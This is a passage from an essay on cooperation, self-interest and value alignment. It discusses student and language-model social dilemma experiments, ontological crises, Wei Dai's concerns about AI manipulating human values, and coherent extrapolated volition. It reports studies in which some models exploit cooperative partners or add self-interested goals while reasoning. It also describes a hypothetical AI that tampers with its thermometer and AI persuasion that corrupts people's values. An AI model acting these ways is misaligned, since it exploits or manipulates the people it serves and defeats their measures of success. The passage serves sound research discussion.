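However, never checking is also stable, because Dana gains nothing by checking if Maya never will. Cooperation can also break down if both know which week is the last. Neither can punish the other after that week, so neither has a selfish reason to check that week. Since what they do the week before won't change that, they have no selfish reason to check then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

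### Students in repeated games

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether more intelligent people are better at this kind of cooperation. The working-paper version describes experiments with 792 students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiment, students took an intelligence test and two days later played repeated games for 45 minutes, in groups of either higher or lower scorers. The researchers didn't tell the students how they were grouped, and very few guessed.

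In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 48 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended, players moved on to a new partner. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, cooperation had risen to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the other.

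The higher-scoring students don't seem to have been kinder. When asked afterwards, they were no more likely than the others to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The groups differed in how they responded to their partners. After a round in which both players had cooperated, students in the lower-scoring group were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them many more later. The higher-scoring students were, if anything, quicker to punish a defector. Proto and colleagues think the lower-scoring students often knew a good strategy but strayed from it when tempted by a short-term gain. In two other games, where deviating from an established pattern brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated about equally well, which fits this explanation.

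The researchers also lowered the chance of another round to 50%. Apart from one unusual session, cooperation was then similar and low in both groups. This is a little surprising, because the threshold for their payoffs, using the formula above, is only (50 − 48) / (50 − 25) = 0.08. But a player who opens with cooperation risks meeting someone who always defects. If the only choices are grim trigger and always defecting, grim trigger is the better choice at a 75% chance of another round when at least 16% of partners also use it. At a 50% chance, at least 38% of partners must use it. The abler students may have cooperated less because cooperating had become riskier, but whatever the reason, they weren't committed to cooperating in all circumstances.

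In a follow-up study, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, with fairly equal payoffs, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. Together, these results suggest that intelligence helps people pursue their long-term interests, with little sign that it weakens self-interest.

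### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Language models seemed to show the opposite pattern. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put each model in a group of four players, who each started with 100 points and could keep them or contribute them to a project. The project doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. If one player keeps the points while the rest contribute, that player ends up with 250 and the others with 150 each. Li and Shirado also gave the models a two-player prisoner's dilemma, and ran each game 100 times per model. The table gives the percentage of trials in which models cooperated.

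| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Group project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model in both conditions, and its cooperation barely fell. But when Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding about the group project, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%, so reasoning by itself can have a large effect. In one five-step example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The game's instructions hadn't told the model to serve itself, so it added that aim while reasoning.

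Li and Shirado then had groups play the project game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting it, but the more copies of o1 a group had, the less it earned. This resembles a 2012 finding by the psychologist David Rand and colleagues that people who decided quickly in such games gave more than people who took their time. Researchers still dispute what that finding means.

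The students and the models faced different incentives. In a single game nobody can retaliate, so a selfish player who reasons well will defect. In the ten-round game, Li and Shirado told the models beforehand only that future interactions were uncertain. The students knew the chance of another round, and they could punish a defector by defecting in turn, which hurt only that partner. In the models' groups of four, a member who stopped contributing to punish a free rider also hurt the other contributors, and members had no separate way to fine a free rider. If all four models had known the odds and followed grim trigger, contributing would have been worthwhile with a one-in-three chance of another round. So a well-informed selfish reasoner might have cooperated among the students and defected in most of the models' games.

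Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *CoopEval*. They told six models to maximise their own points, which is about as close as any experiment has come to Kant's devils. In one-off games, the five newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation for selfish play in newer models, though the instructions here also encouraged them to play selfishly.

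The researchers then changed the rules of the games. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in single games. When they played the same partners repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, the average rose to 0.59. It rose to 0.70 when models could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, and to 0.80 when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. Most of the reasons the models gave for cooperating included their own gain. Seeing a stranger's record helped much less, with averages of 0.23 and 0.32 in two versions. In a simulation where better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones, repeated play with the same partners reached 0.99, because the rules punished defectors and selection for selfish success therefore made the population more cooperative.

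Punishment doesn't always have this effect. In a public goods game like the group project, letting people fine each other raises final contributions by about 12 tokens, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). When language models played the same game, fines slightly lowered contributions at every model size tested. The models fined high contributors more, and free riders retaliated against the cooperators who fined them.

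A long memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B cooperated 99% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when given one past round, but only 25% of the time when given 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time at both lengths. Some selfish-looking behaviour doesn't benefit the model. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined a task in which agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and its private reasoning was full of words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position", although the task involved no market.

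#### The last round

Moral concern is easier to distinguish from enlightened self-interest when players have nothing left to gain by cooperating. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 kinds of game, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Dana and Maya's. The models knew the number of rounds in advance. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of the cooperation games and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

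Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as an intelligent, purely self-interested agent would. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as worthwhile for its own sake, but grants that the model may simply not apply backward reasoning to these games. Opus 4.6's cooperation was also conditional, since it rarely cooperated after its partner had defected. Similarly, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that recent reasoning models from three companies cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

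Overall cooperation in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell across several generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. These comparisons are rough, because Affonso tested nine of the strongest models only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination, while the other sixteen also played each other. Still, if cooperation falls as one company's models improve and rises as another's do, intelligence alone probably doesn't determine it. Developers can apparently train capable models to be more or less cooperative, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

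### When power grows faster than concern

Enlightened self-interest keeps people cooperative only while they need each other. Dana checks Maya's samples because Maya could otherwise stop checking hers. Kant's devils obey their constitution because none of them can defeat all the others. If one became intelligent enough to no longer need the others, or could do terrible harm in a single act, the threat of later punishment might not restrain him.

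The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a version of this worry in 2008 and developed it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that using drugs or genetic changes to make people more intelligent would speed up science, which puts destructive weapons within reach of more people. Only a few people would need to use such weapons to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would use one if they could. If 1,000 people can make it, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1%. If 10 million can, about ten of them would. The danger grows even if nobody becomes more selfish. Persson and Savulescu concluded that it is urgent to find ways to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice, which they call moral enhancement, and that making people more intelligent without it is too risky.

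John Harris, a philosopher who favours enhancement, objected that waiting would delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese extend this objection to moral enhancement in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, since it also depends on scientific progress. Fenton (2010) similarly argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that it may take more intelligent scientists to make moral enhancement possible. These replies are strongest if the research is slow and the danger is still distant. If weapons spread before anyone learns how to improve people's motives, greater intelligence will have made things worse in the meantime.

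Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether cognitive enhancement can be separated from moral enhancement. They argue that improving someone's mind partly requires promoting certain moral goods, because a mind can't flourish without them. That may be true of a broad ideal of a good thinker. But the Warwick students with higher test scores cooperated more without reporting more moral motives, so at least the narrower abilities those tests measure can differ without motives differing too.

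Other critics doubt that anyone could be trusted with the project. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, points out that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, the people writing the rules for improving everyone else would be flawed too. Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, objects that whoever ran the programme would hold power over the people it changed. He applies this objection even to an imaginary machine that would intervene only when someone chose to do wrong. He expects any real technology for shaping people's dispositions to be used more for ill than for good.

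## What happens to values in situations they were not formed for

Better motives won't help much if people no longer know what their values require. Dana already had this problem with true but misleading sentences, and neither consistency nor kindness could settle it. As people gain knowledge and power, the same could happen to more of their values, even if they reason perfectly. Standards that once agreed may conflict, a concept may turn out not to fit the world, and people's judgements may become unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

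### When good standards come apart

Two measures can agree closely in most cases and still rank different people highest. In tennis, for example, players with faster serves tend to be better, but the players with the fastest serves on record weren't the best of their time (Lewis, 2014, *Why the tails come apart*).

This happens because other things matter too. Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above. (A standard deviation measures spread, and only about 2% of people are more than two above average.) The most conscientious of the 10 is typically about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 is about 3 above, for a total of 6. So the richest person is probably not one of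 the 10 most intelligent.

Now suppose Dana can choose among many possible lives, and that pleasure and achievement both follow a bell curve across these lives, with a correlation of 0.9. She picks the life with the most pleasure. If it lies *t* standard deviations above average for pleasure, its expected position for achievement is 0.9*t*. For any correlation *r*, the chance that it is at least as extreme for achievement as for pleasure is

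1 − Φ(*t* × √((1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)))

where Φ again converts a number into a probability. At a correlation of 0.9, the square root is about 0.23.

| Lives to choose from | Typical position of the best for pleasure | Its expected position for achievement | Chance it is as extreme for achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 19% |
| 1 trillion | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5% |

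For any correlation below 1, this chance falls towards zero as *t* rises. Greater intelligence lets Dana consider more lives, which makes it less likely that the best life by one standard is equally outstanding by the other.

But the loss in the table is mild. A life 6.4 standard deviations above average for achievement is still extraordinary. Lewis also points out that if you can measure only one quality, the option that scores highest on it is still your best bet.

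A more serious problem is that the correlation may hold only for ordinary lives. Pleasure, achievement and satisfied desire usually go together for Dana because finishing difficult work pleases her and she mostly wants things she can work for. With enough power, she could separate them. She could take a drug that kept her in bed, permanently blissful and achieving nothing. She could change her brain so that she wanted only what she already has. Or she could make great discoveries while hating every day of the work. Each of these lives goes very well by one account of wellbeing and badly by another. Dana didn't need to know which account she believed while none of these lives was possible.

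In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a mild version of this in research on happiness. He reports that Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. He imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples fit several definitions equally well, so two people could learn different definitions and still agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They would discover the difference only when they compared Costa Rica with Finland.

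Alexander thinks moral systems have the same problem. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, agree with religious believers that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But he jokes that if they had unlimited power, utilitarians ought to fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers ought to spend all their time singing praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

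This made him doubt that correlation was the right comparison. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but the utilitarians' universe would appal the believers rather than be their second choice. He instead compares the systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region. One person may also have been following several lines at once without noticing. Every extreme then seems wrong to him, much as every way out of the mere addition paradox does.

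One of Alexander's readers suggested a cautious rule of scoring each option by several standards and choosing the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose Dana's present life scores 5 for pleasure, 5 for satisfied desire and 5 for achievement. The bliss drug scores 100, 10 and 0, while a better job with more free time scores 8, 7 and 8. The rule selects the job, and it would never select an option that left her worse off than now by any of the three standards. But it would also reject a life that scored 100, 100 and 4. The result also depends on which standards she includes and how she puts them on a common scale.

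Another reader proposed staying within situations where the standards agree and expanding that range slowly. That is sensible as long as people control the pace, but new technology keeps forcing choices on people who never asked for them.

Alexander says the problem affects only those who, like him, think morality depends on people's conception of it. If there are moral facts, people should just do what is right. But they would still have to discover those facts, and much of their evidence would be judgements about ordinary cases, which fit all the rival systems.

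### When a concept no longer fits the world

A value can also fail when an agent adopts a better model of the world that no longer contains the thing the value was about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is its model of what exists. His example is a machine whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell whether it is achieving its goal.

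The programmers could define the goal by the machine's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever theory of physics the machine uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the room to be warm, and a machine that pursues only the readings might tamper with the thermometer.

De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from its old model of the world into its new one. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searches for probabilities that match the positions in each model to those in the other. It favours matches that make the two models' predictions about the agent's movements and what it will see agree as closely as possible.

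In the best of ten runs, the new ends matched the old ends, the new second position matched the old second, and the new fourth matched the old third. The middle position matched the old second and third, each with a probability of about one half. The agent then values each new position by averaging the values of the old positions it matches. The right-hand end gets 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect.

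The answer is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand in the second position from the left. The same probabilities give a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. Perhaps the agent should care half as much about the middle, or perhaps it shouldn't care about it at all. The old goal doesn't determine which, because the old model had no middle position. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation to use on large models.

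Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes similar difficulties in getting an AI to make diamonds. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since carbon atoms contain protons, which contain quarks, which might contain something else. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model of the world.

People seem to cope well with such discoveries. They still wanted warm rooms after physicists worked out what heat is. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human case, but Wei Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because a world of people and objects is much the same with or without God. He thinks people mostly keep their everyday concepts and use physics only to improve their predictions. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers usually choose examples where it is fairly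 obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* offers the more optimistic explanation that people survive these crises because their values and sense of self are imprecise. That may be right, but imprecise values can survive partly by turning into different ones.

#### Copying a person

It is much harder to see how self-interest could survive copying. Suppose a machine would scan Dana, painlessly destroy her body, and build two exact copies of her in separate rooms. The copy in the left room would have a painful operation, and the copy in the right room would become head of the laboratory. Dana, thinking only of herself, has to decide whether to step into the machine.

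If both copies are Dana, they must be the same person, yet one is in agony and the other isn't. If only one of them is Dana, nothing about the copies determines which. If neither is, Dana dies in the machine. But many people think she would have survived if the machine had made only one copy, and it would be strange if making a second one killed her. Dana may know every physical fact about the machine and still not know which copy, if either, is her. Her concern for herself gave clear guidance only because she had never had more than one future self.

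None of the proposed repairs fully restores that guidance:

- **Translating the old value.** Both copies match Dana equally well, so a translation like de Blanc's might treat copying as a fair gamble between the pain and the promotion. But in a gamble there is a chance that nobody suffers, and here someone who remembers being Dana certainly will.
- **Using perceptions.** Dana could aim for pleasant experiences, but both copies will have experiences, and she would still need to know which ones count as hers.
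- **Tracing the concept to its cause.** One of Wei Dai's readers suggested that a value already refers to whatever in the world gives rise to our everyday concept. This works for heat. It doesn't help Dana, because her concept of herself developed in a world with no copies.
- **Replacing the concept.** Dana could follow Parfit and care about connections of memory and intention, which she has with both copies. This gives her a reason to care about each of them. But it is arguably a new value, and she still has to decide whether two such futures matter twice as much as one.

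Wei Dai raises the possibility that no principled solution exists.

Another of his readers points out that copying would also create a problem for equality. Suppose one of a town's 1,000 voters makes 2,000 copies of herself. If each copy gets a vote, she and her copies have 2,001 of the 3,000 votes and can decide every election. If the copies get none, 2,000 people with lives of their own have no say. Someone who believes in treating everyone equally has good reason to object to both outcomes.

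### When people's judgements misfire

Even if people's concepts still apply, their judgements may not be reliable. Machine-learning researchers call it distributional shift when a system meets situations unlike those it learned from. A program that learned to recognise cows from photographs of them in green fields may fail to recognise one on a beach. Researchers can also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a system give a wrong answer.

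Wei Dai suggested in December 2018 that human values probably have the same weaknesses (his posts are listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page). The first of the two problems he raised would arise even with an AI that sincerely tried to help. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them things far more tempting than today's most addictive games. While searching for what people like best, it might in effect be searching for adversarial examples, options that people find irresistible for bad reasons. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

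The second problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve somebody else. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether a person has adopted the values they wanted to instil. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which is much harder. People who are sure of their values could tell their AI to block any message that might change those values, but anyone who thinks they still have something to learn would lose the chance to learn it.

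To show how quickly intuition can stop giving clear answers, Dai describes a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have accidentally evolved. Is it wrong to shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, if nobody plans to restart it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in another copy? Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

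Rohin Shah replied that the analogy with machine learning is weaker than it seems. He agreed that people's quick judgements would be badly wrong outside familiar conditions, but thought they could use explicit reasoning to recognize that a situation was strange. Human reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those it evolved in, whereas image-recognition programs can fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from.

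Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. He suggested that cults show human persuaders can already get past both. Even if the safeguard usually works against humans, it might not work against a much more capable AI. The trolley cases also give Dai some support, since their order affected philosophers' verdicts despite their training and time to reflect. But this effect changed some people's answers to hard questions, which is much less drastic than values producing random answers.

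Another reader disagreed with Dai, arguing that the danger comes from reflection and that gut feelings guard against it. A grand theory may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and then only a gut feeling that this is wrong keeps someone from acting on the theory. Dai again replied that reflection and gut feelings should check each other. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what to do when they disagree, which is likely to happen more often as situations become stranger.

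Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that some situations make people behave badly and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values, but he differed mainly about priorities and remedies. He argued that the details of the problem and its solutions have little in common with those of security flaws in machine learning. He suggested studying which pressures corrupt people's values, building AI systems that are good at helping people work out what they want, and changing institutions or the default settings of manipulative technologies. He also suggested that an AI could defer to an idealised version of its user. He kept working on how to make an AI try to do what its user wants because he thought he could contribute most there.

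Another objection is that a value can't misfire, because the value is the standard of success. If Dana comes to love the bliss drug, then perhaps she now values it and nothing has gone wrong. Dai answered that a person's values probably make sense only within a limited range of situations, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random responses outside that range as what the person really values. In practice, we have a reason to distrust Dana's later enthusiasm if her verdict on the drug changes with the order of the questions, or if she would have refused the drug had she known how it would change her. These signs can't settle every case, because people also come to value things, such as parenthood, that they couldn't have appreciated beforehand.

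An AI that takes Dai's worry seriously faces a dilemma when it meets a choice that its user's present values don't cover. Asking the user means explaining the choice, and the explanation might itself distort the user's judgement. But if the AI never asks and takes only actions that seem safe, it may do very little good.

### Ants giving instructions to humans

The difficulties are greatest when the AI understands things that people never could. In Conitzer's first scenario, humans carry out tasks that ants understand but let the ants die of a disease that is beyond their understanding. He then considers six other arrangements. Throughout, he assumes that the humans faithfully follow whatever form of alignment they have and that the ants' brains don't improve much. He makes the same assumption about people's brains in the real case of people and AI.

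| What guides or limits the humans | What happens |
|---|---|
| They seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| They may study disease, but help only with familiar tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and let the colonies collapse |
| They may give the ants information but not act | They can't explain infection, and the ants are helpless |
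| They may act on their own theories, but only in ways ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| They may do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with laboratories that protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| They do what the ants would want if they understood | A council argues about what that is |

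Strict limits stop the humans from doing strange things on the ants' behalf, but also from saving them. With looser limits, the humans have to make decisions that the ants' values don't settle. An ant would presumably want the antifungal if it could understand what one was, so the humans can make a good guess there. But the council also decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. No ant has ever wanted or not wanted this. Conitzer doubts that it is even meaningful to ask whether an ant would, because an ant that understood the question would have to be a very different creature.

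If the council gave up on interpretation and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying mainly on its own view of what is good for ants, as Conitzer notes. It would also be choosing one of several standards that probably led to the same results while ants lived ordinary lives.

This might be acceptable if moral realism is true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A superintelligent AI would then be more likely than people to discover those facts. It would still have to act on them, and people might not like the results. Conitzer asks whether we would accept the right thing if it turned out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a society of lizards. He suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI really well might require solving every sensible problem in philosophy, though he thinks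 reasonably good solutions may be possible without that.

Unlike the ants, people might be able, with a lot of effort and help, to understand enough of what an AI knows to take part in its decisions. Conitzer considers this possible but sees no reason to be confident about it, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can understand.

People, unlike ants, can also ask for results without understanding the means. A patient can ask a doctor to cure her without knowing any biology, because she understands what it is to be well and can usually tell whether the treatment worked. An AI could serve many human values this way, including most of what people want from medicine. The method fails when people can't evaluate the result either. If the doctor offers to replace the patient with two healthy copies, no one, including the copies, could tell by examining them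 whether she got what she asked for.

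## What people would value if they knew more and thought longer

Conitzer's council tried to judge the ants' interests by what they would want if they understood more. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed the same standard for people. A person's extrapolated values are the ones she would hold if she knew more, reasoned better and had longer to reflect. They might guide an AI in situations that her present values don't cover, provided there is a fact about what she would value. Extrapolated values could guide an AI that serves everyone only if they also agreed from person to person.

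### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave Fred box A would be following his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole and act on the parts that agree.

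The AI would start with everyone now alive, and its programmers would count for no more than anyone else. Yudkowsky considered giving each person a separate AI-guided future instead, but he thought this would fix the rules for how people affect each other before anyone could correct them. If people started with a collective process, they could later decide to leave individuals alone, but they couldn't switch from separate processes to a collective one. He left the extrapolated population to vote on whether to include chimpanzees. Bostrom later pointed out that programmers would still have to choose the starting group, including whether to count embryos. He also noted that the humans in it might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds.

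The AI would then predict how these people would change in four ways. They would know more, so Dana would learn whether Tom was likely to mislabel samples again. They would think faster and better, so she might find a way to protect the patients without ruining him. They would also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and if he hated less, the idea would horrify him. The AI would leave the murder out of his volition. Finally, they would have grown up further together, because Yudkowsky thought someone who matured alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what people want.

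To find agreement, the AI would consider three properties of each predicted wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts the person's other wishes, as Dana's circular preferences do. Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. A wish would count for more if many people shared it, and if they held it strongly and without muddle, so a clear, strong preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

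Preventing something would require less agreement than making it happen. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. This isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. (While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky began to doubt that these rules belonged in the first version of the system, since a requirement to compromise might make the programmers' starting rules too hard to replace.)

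Where people's extrapolated wishes conflicted, the AI would leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If its predictions became too chaotic, it would ask a programmer for help or shut down. It might find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could then try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", but must never force an answer.

The system would first work out what should replace it, which might be a better AI, a constitution or nothing. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky restated the idea in terms of reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches when she has adjusted her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The AI would consider all the equilibria that humans might reach and write the replacement with the most coherent support among them.

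Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. But he noted that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the year 2000, including changes that most people now consider progress, so a judge's horror might not indicate a mistake. He admitted that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still wouldn't write a bill of rights into the system, because he expected that at least three of any ten rights he chose would be wrong. Programmers therefore have good reason to be humble about choosing rights, but their humility wouldn't do much to protect the 20%.

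### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers had developed similar ideas long before. Roderick Firth (1952) suggested that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine every consequence vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. The observer isn't an improved version of anyone in particular, so the theory suits questions about right and wrong better than questions about what is good for Dana.

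Peter Railton (1986) instead identified a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed a similar account of what people have reason to do. He stressed that a person's fully rational self is an adviser, not an example to copy. Suppose a squash player has just lost and is furious. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player would probably hit his opponent if he got that close, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave. Smith also argued that fully rational people would all want the same things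 done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind he was describing.

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from actual people, as Railton and Smith do, and looks for an answer that covers everyone, as Firth does. But it is a plan for a machine rather than a theory of what "good" or "right" means. This makes some objections less serious, because a machine can refrain from acting where there is no answer, while a theory of what is good for people would be incomplete.

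### Whether there is one result

Suppose an idealised Dana considers ten arguments about honesty and loyalty. She could hear them in 3,628,800 different orders. The order of a few trolley cases affected which principles professional philosophers endorsed, so the order of these arguments might affect her too.

David Sobel (1994) found a harder problem with experiences. To judge which of two lives would be better for her, Dana would need to know what living each one is like, but some lives depend on ignorance of others. Once she remembers twenty years as a travelling musician, she can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in a closed religious community, having known nothing else. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but her verdict might then depend on how the memories came back or what she was like when they did.

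Connie Rosati (1995) added that a person's character affects what she gets out of an experience, so no neutral version of Dana exists to make the comparison. Someone who could appreciate every possible life might share so little of Dana's character that that person's preferences wouldn't show what is good for Dana.

The best reply is to consider many idealised versions of Dana rather than one. An AI could predict what she would conclude after encountering arguments and experiences in many different orders, and act only where nearly all the versions agree. If 97% of them would report Tom, the order hardly matters. If they split evenly, she has no settled extrapolated value on the question, and the AI should leave the decision to her. Yudkowsky's measure of spread works roughly this way. The drawback is that the AI may have little to offer in unfamiliar situations, where the versions are most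 likely to disagree and where Dana most needs help.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had tentatively favoured the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, but he came to think it has problems with circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. For example, defining wisdom as whatever a wiser version of Dana would call wisdom is circular. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead ask what Dana would mean by "wisdom" if she knew more and thought faster, then ask what that wiser Dana would mean by it, and so on. This removes the circularity, but the answer depends on where she starts and when the process stops, so the indeterminacy remains.

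### Why the idealised person's verdict should count

Even if there were only one idealised Dana, the actual Dana could ask why she should follow the idealised Dana's advice. Lonnie has an easy answer, because he wants to feel better and his informed self knows how. The question gets harder as the idealised person becomes less like the actual one. Sobel worried that an idealised person might see our lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think us better off dead. Railton's theory offers some protection, since it relies on what the idealised person would want for herself if she were about to be in the actual person's position. But she might still find that position unbearable.

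In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more ordinary example. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's and would spend the money differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many people would do what this reflective self recommends. The reflective self would also struggle to persuade them, just as you would struggle to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

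Smith replies that if you believe you would want something once you were free of every mistake, and you still don't want it at all, you are being incoherent by your own standards. This is convincing for changes that only remove mistakes, such as telling Lonnie about the milk. But another fifty years of life or a different character would do more than that. If Dana ended up caring less about her friends, she might reasonably see that as a loss.

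Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He thinks that someone helping a friend should act on the friend's volition only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He also denies that his system's output would have any moral authority, and says he would not feel obliged to change his opinions to match it. He defends the system as a fair way to start and as a source of emergency help for humanity.

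Carlsmith still accepts the modest points that a person can make mistakes about how to get what she already values, and that she can choose how much authority to give to what various hypothetical people would think. But he worries about passivity. A person can't go on forever trying to match the person she "would become", because she partly has to create that person. If Dana makes every decision by predicting what her idealised self would decide, and her idealised self does the same, nobody ever decides anything. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem and concluded that people should work out their own philosophies without consulting their extrapolated volitions.

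### Values with an evolutionary history

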